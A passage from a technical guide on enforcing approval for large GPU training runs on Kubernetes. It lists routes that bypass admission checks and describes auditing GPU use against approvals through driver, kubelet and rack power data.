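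Starting the 512-GPU run this way would require access to 64 machines with 8 GPUs each. Few researchers have that access, but an administrator of the tool that configures the machines might. The organisation should require a second person to review changes to that tool, as it would for changes to the gate.

Kubernetes also lists three interfaces that let people affect workloads without going through admission:

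- The kubelet has its own interface, through which an authorised user can run commands in existing containers. A rule that stops people from opening a command line through the API server doesn't cover it. The operator should restrict network access to it and avoid granting the broad `nodes/proxy` permission, even for reading.
- Anyone who can write directly to the etcd database can create workloads there. Only the API server and backup tools should hold credentials for it.
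- The container runtime, the program on each machine that runs containers, accepts commands through a local socket. Only the machine's root user should have access, and policies should keep Pods from mounting the socket.

Using the kubelet's interface or etcd directly leaves no entry in the Kubernetes audit log. Restricting who can log in to the machines, especially as root, reduces the risk from all three interfaces and from static Pods.

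If a user names a node in a Pod's manifest, the Pod skips the scheduler but still goes through admission. If the Pod uses a claim, the kubelet won't run it until the claim has devices allocated and is reserved for that Pod.

### Other schedulers and clusters

The check also misses any GPUs an organisation has outside Kubernetes, such as those run under Slurm, a scheduler common on research supercomputers, or those in virtual machines that researchers rent directly from a cloud provider. Operators can set the same 64-GPU threshold in Slurm's own limits and submission checks, and cloud providers let customers cap the number of GPUs in an account. Assigning each machine to a single scheduler also helps, because everyone then knows which rule governs it.

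Large developers often have several Kubernetes clusters, and each API server enforces only its own policies. If one of ten clusters lacks the approval rule, a researcher with access to that cluster can run an unapproved job there. The operator should distribute the same policies to every cluster from one reviewed source, and run the regular test, a dry run of an unapproved 512-GPU job, in each one.

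Kueue's MultiKueue feature sends jobs from a manager cluster to worker clusters. An approval check on the manager doesn't cover jobs submitted directly to a worker, so ordinary users shouldn't have permission to create jobs there. MultiKueue also doesn't copy DRA DeviceClasses or claim templates between clusters, so an `eight-gpus` template could request 8 GPUs on the manager and 16 on a worker unless administrators keep the templates identical.

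### Comparing GPU use with approvals

Each of these measures works only if the operator has anticipated the gap. A separate check can list the GPUs in use and check whether an approved job or a permitted small job accounts for each one.

The check needs three sources of information. The GPU driver on each machine reports which GPUs are busy, regardless of what started the program. Through its `PodResourcesLister` interface, the kubelet reports which devices it has assigned to which containers and, for DRA, the name of the claim. The approval records show which jobs may use more than 64 GPUs.

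Suppose the drivers report 1,600 busy GPUs, of which the kubelets have assigned 1,536 to Pods. The other 64 are doing work that Kubernetes didn't assign, so someone should look for a privileged container or a program started directly on a machine. Approved jobs use 1,024 of the 1,536, and jobs below the threshold use 384. The remaining 128 are in Pods that belong to a large job without approval, perhaps one that started before the rule took effect or one in an exempt namespace.

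The check should compare individual GPUs by their unique identifiers, not just compare totals. If 64 GPUs were assigned to Pods but idle, and another 64 were busy without being assigned, the totals of assigned and busy GPUs would match. The NVIDIA driver in the CNCF walkthrough publishes these identifiers in its ResourceSlices.

Kubernetes is developing a simpler report for DRA that gives the total, allocated and available number of devices in each pool. The feature is still in alpha, and each request produces a single snapshot. The report could show that more GPUs are allocated than the approvals cover, but because it relies on claims, it can't detect a program that uses a GPU without a claim. Some differences will also be harmless. For example, a group of Pods that shares a claim keeps its GPUs until someone deletes the group, even after the last Pod has gone.

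The information about claims is only as reliable as the programs that write it. Kubernetes' *Hardening Guide* recommends giving those programs only the permissions they need to update a claim's status. A researcher who could edit the status might make his GPUs appear to belong to an approved job.

The list of machines should come from purchase records and cloud bills, because a list taken from Kubernetes leaves out any machine that isn't in a cluster. A team other than the cluster's administrators should run the comparison and receive the data directly.

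An administrator with root access to a machine could still falsify what its driver and kubelet report. Power measurements from the racks are harder to alter. NVIDIA's H100 is rated for a maximum of 700 watts, so 512 of them can draw about 358 kilowatts, and a training run keeps them busy for days or weeks. If the drivers report that those GPUs are idle while the racks draw that much power, someone should inspect the machines.
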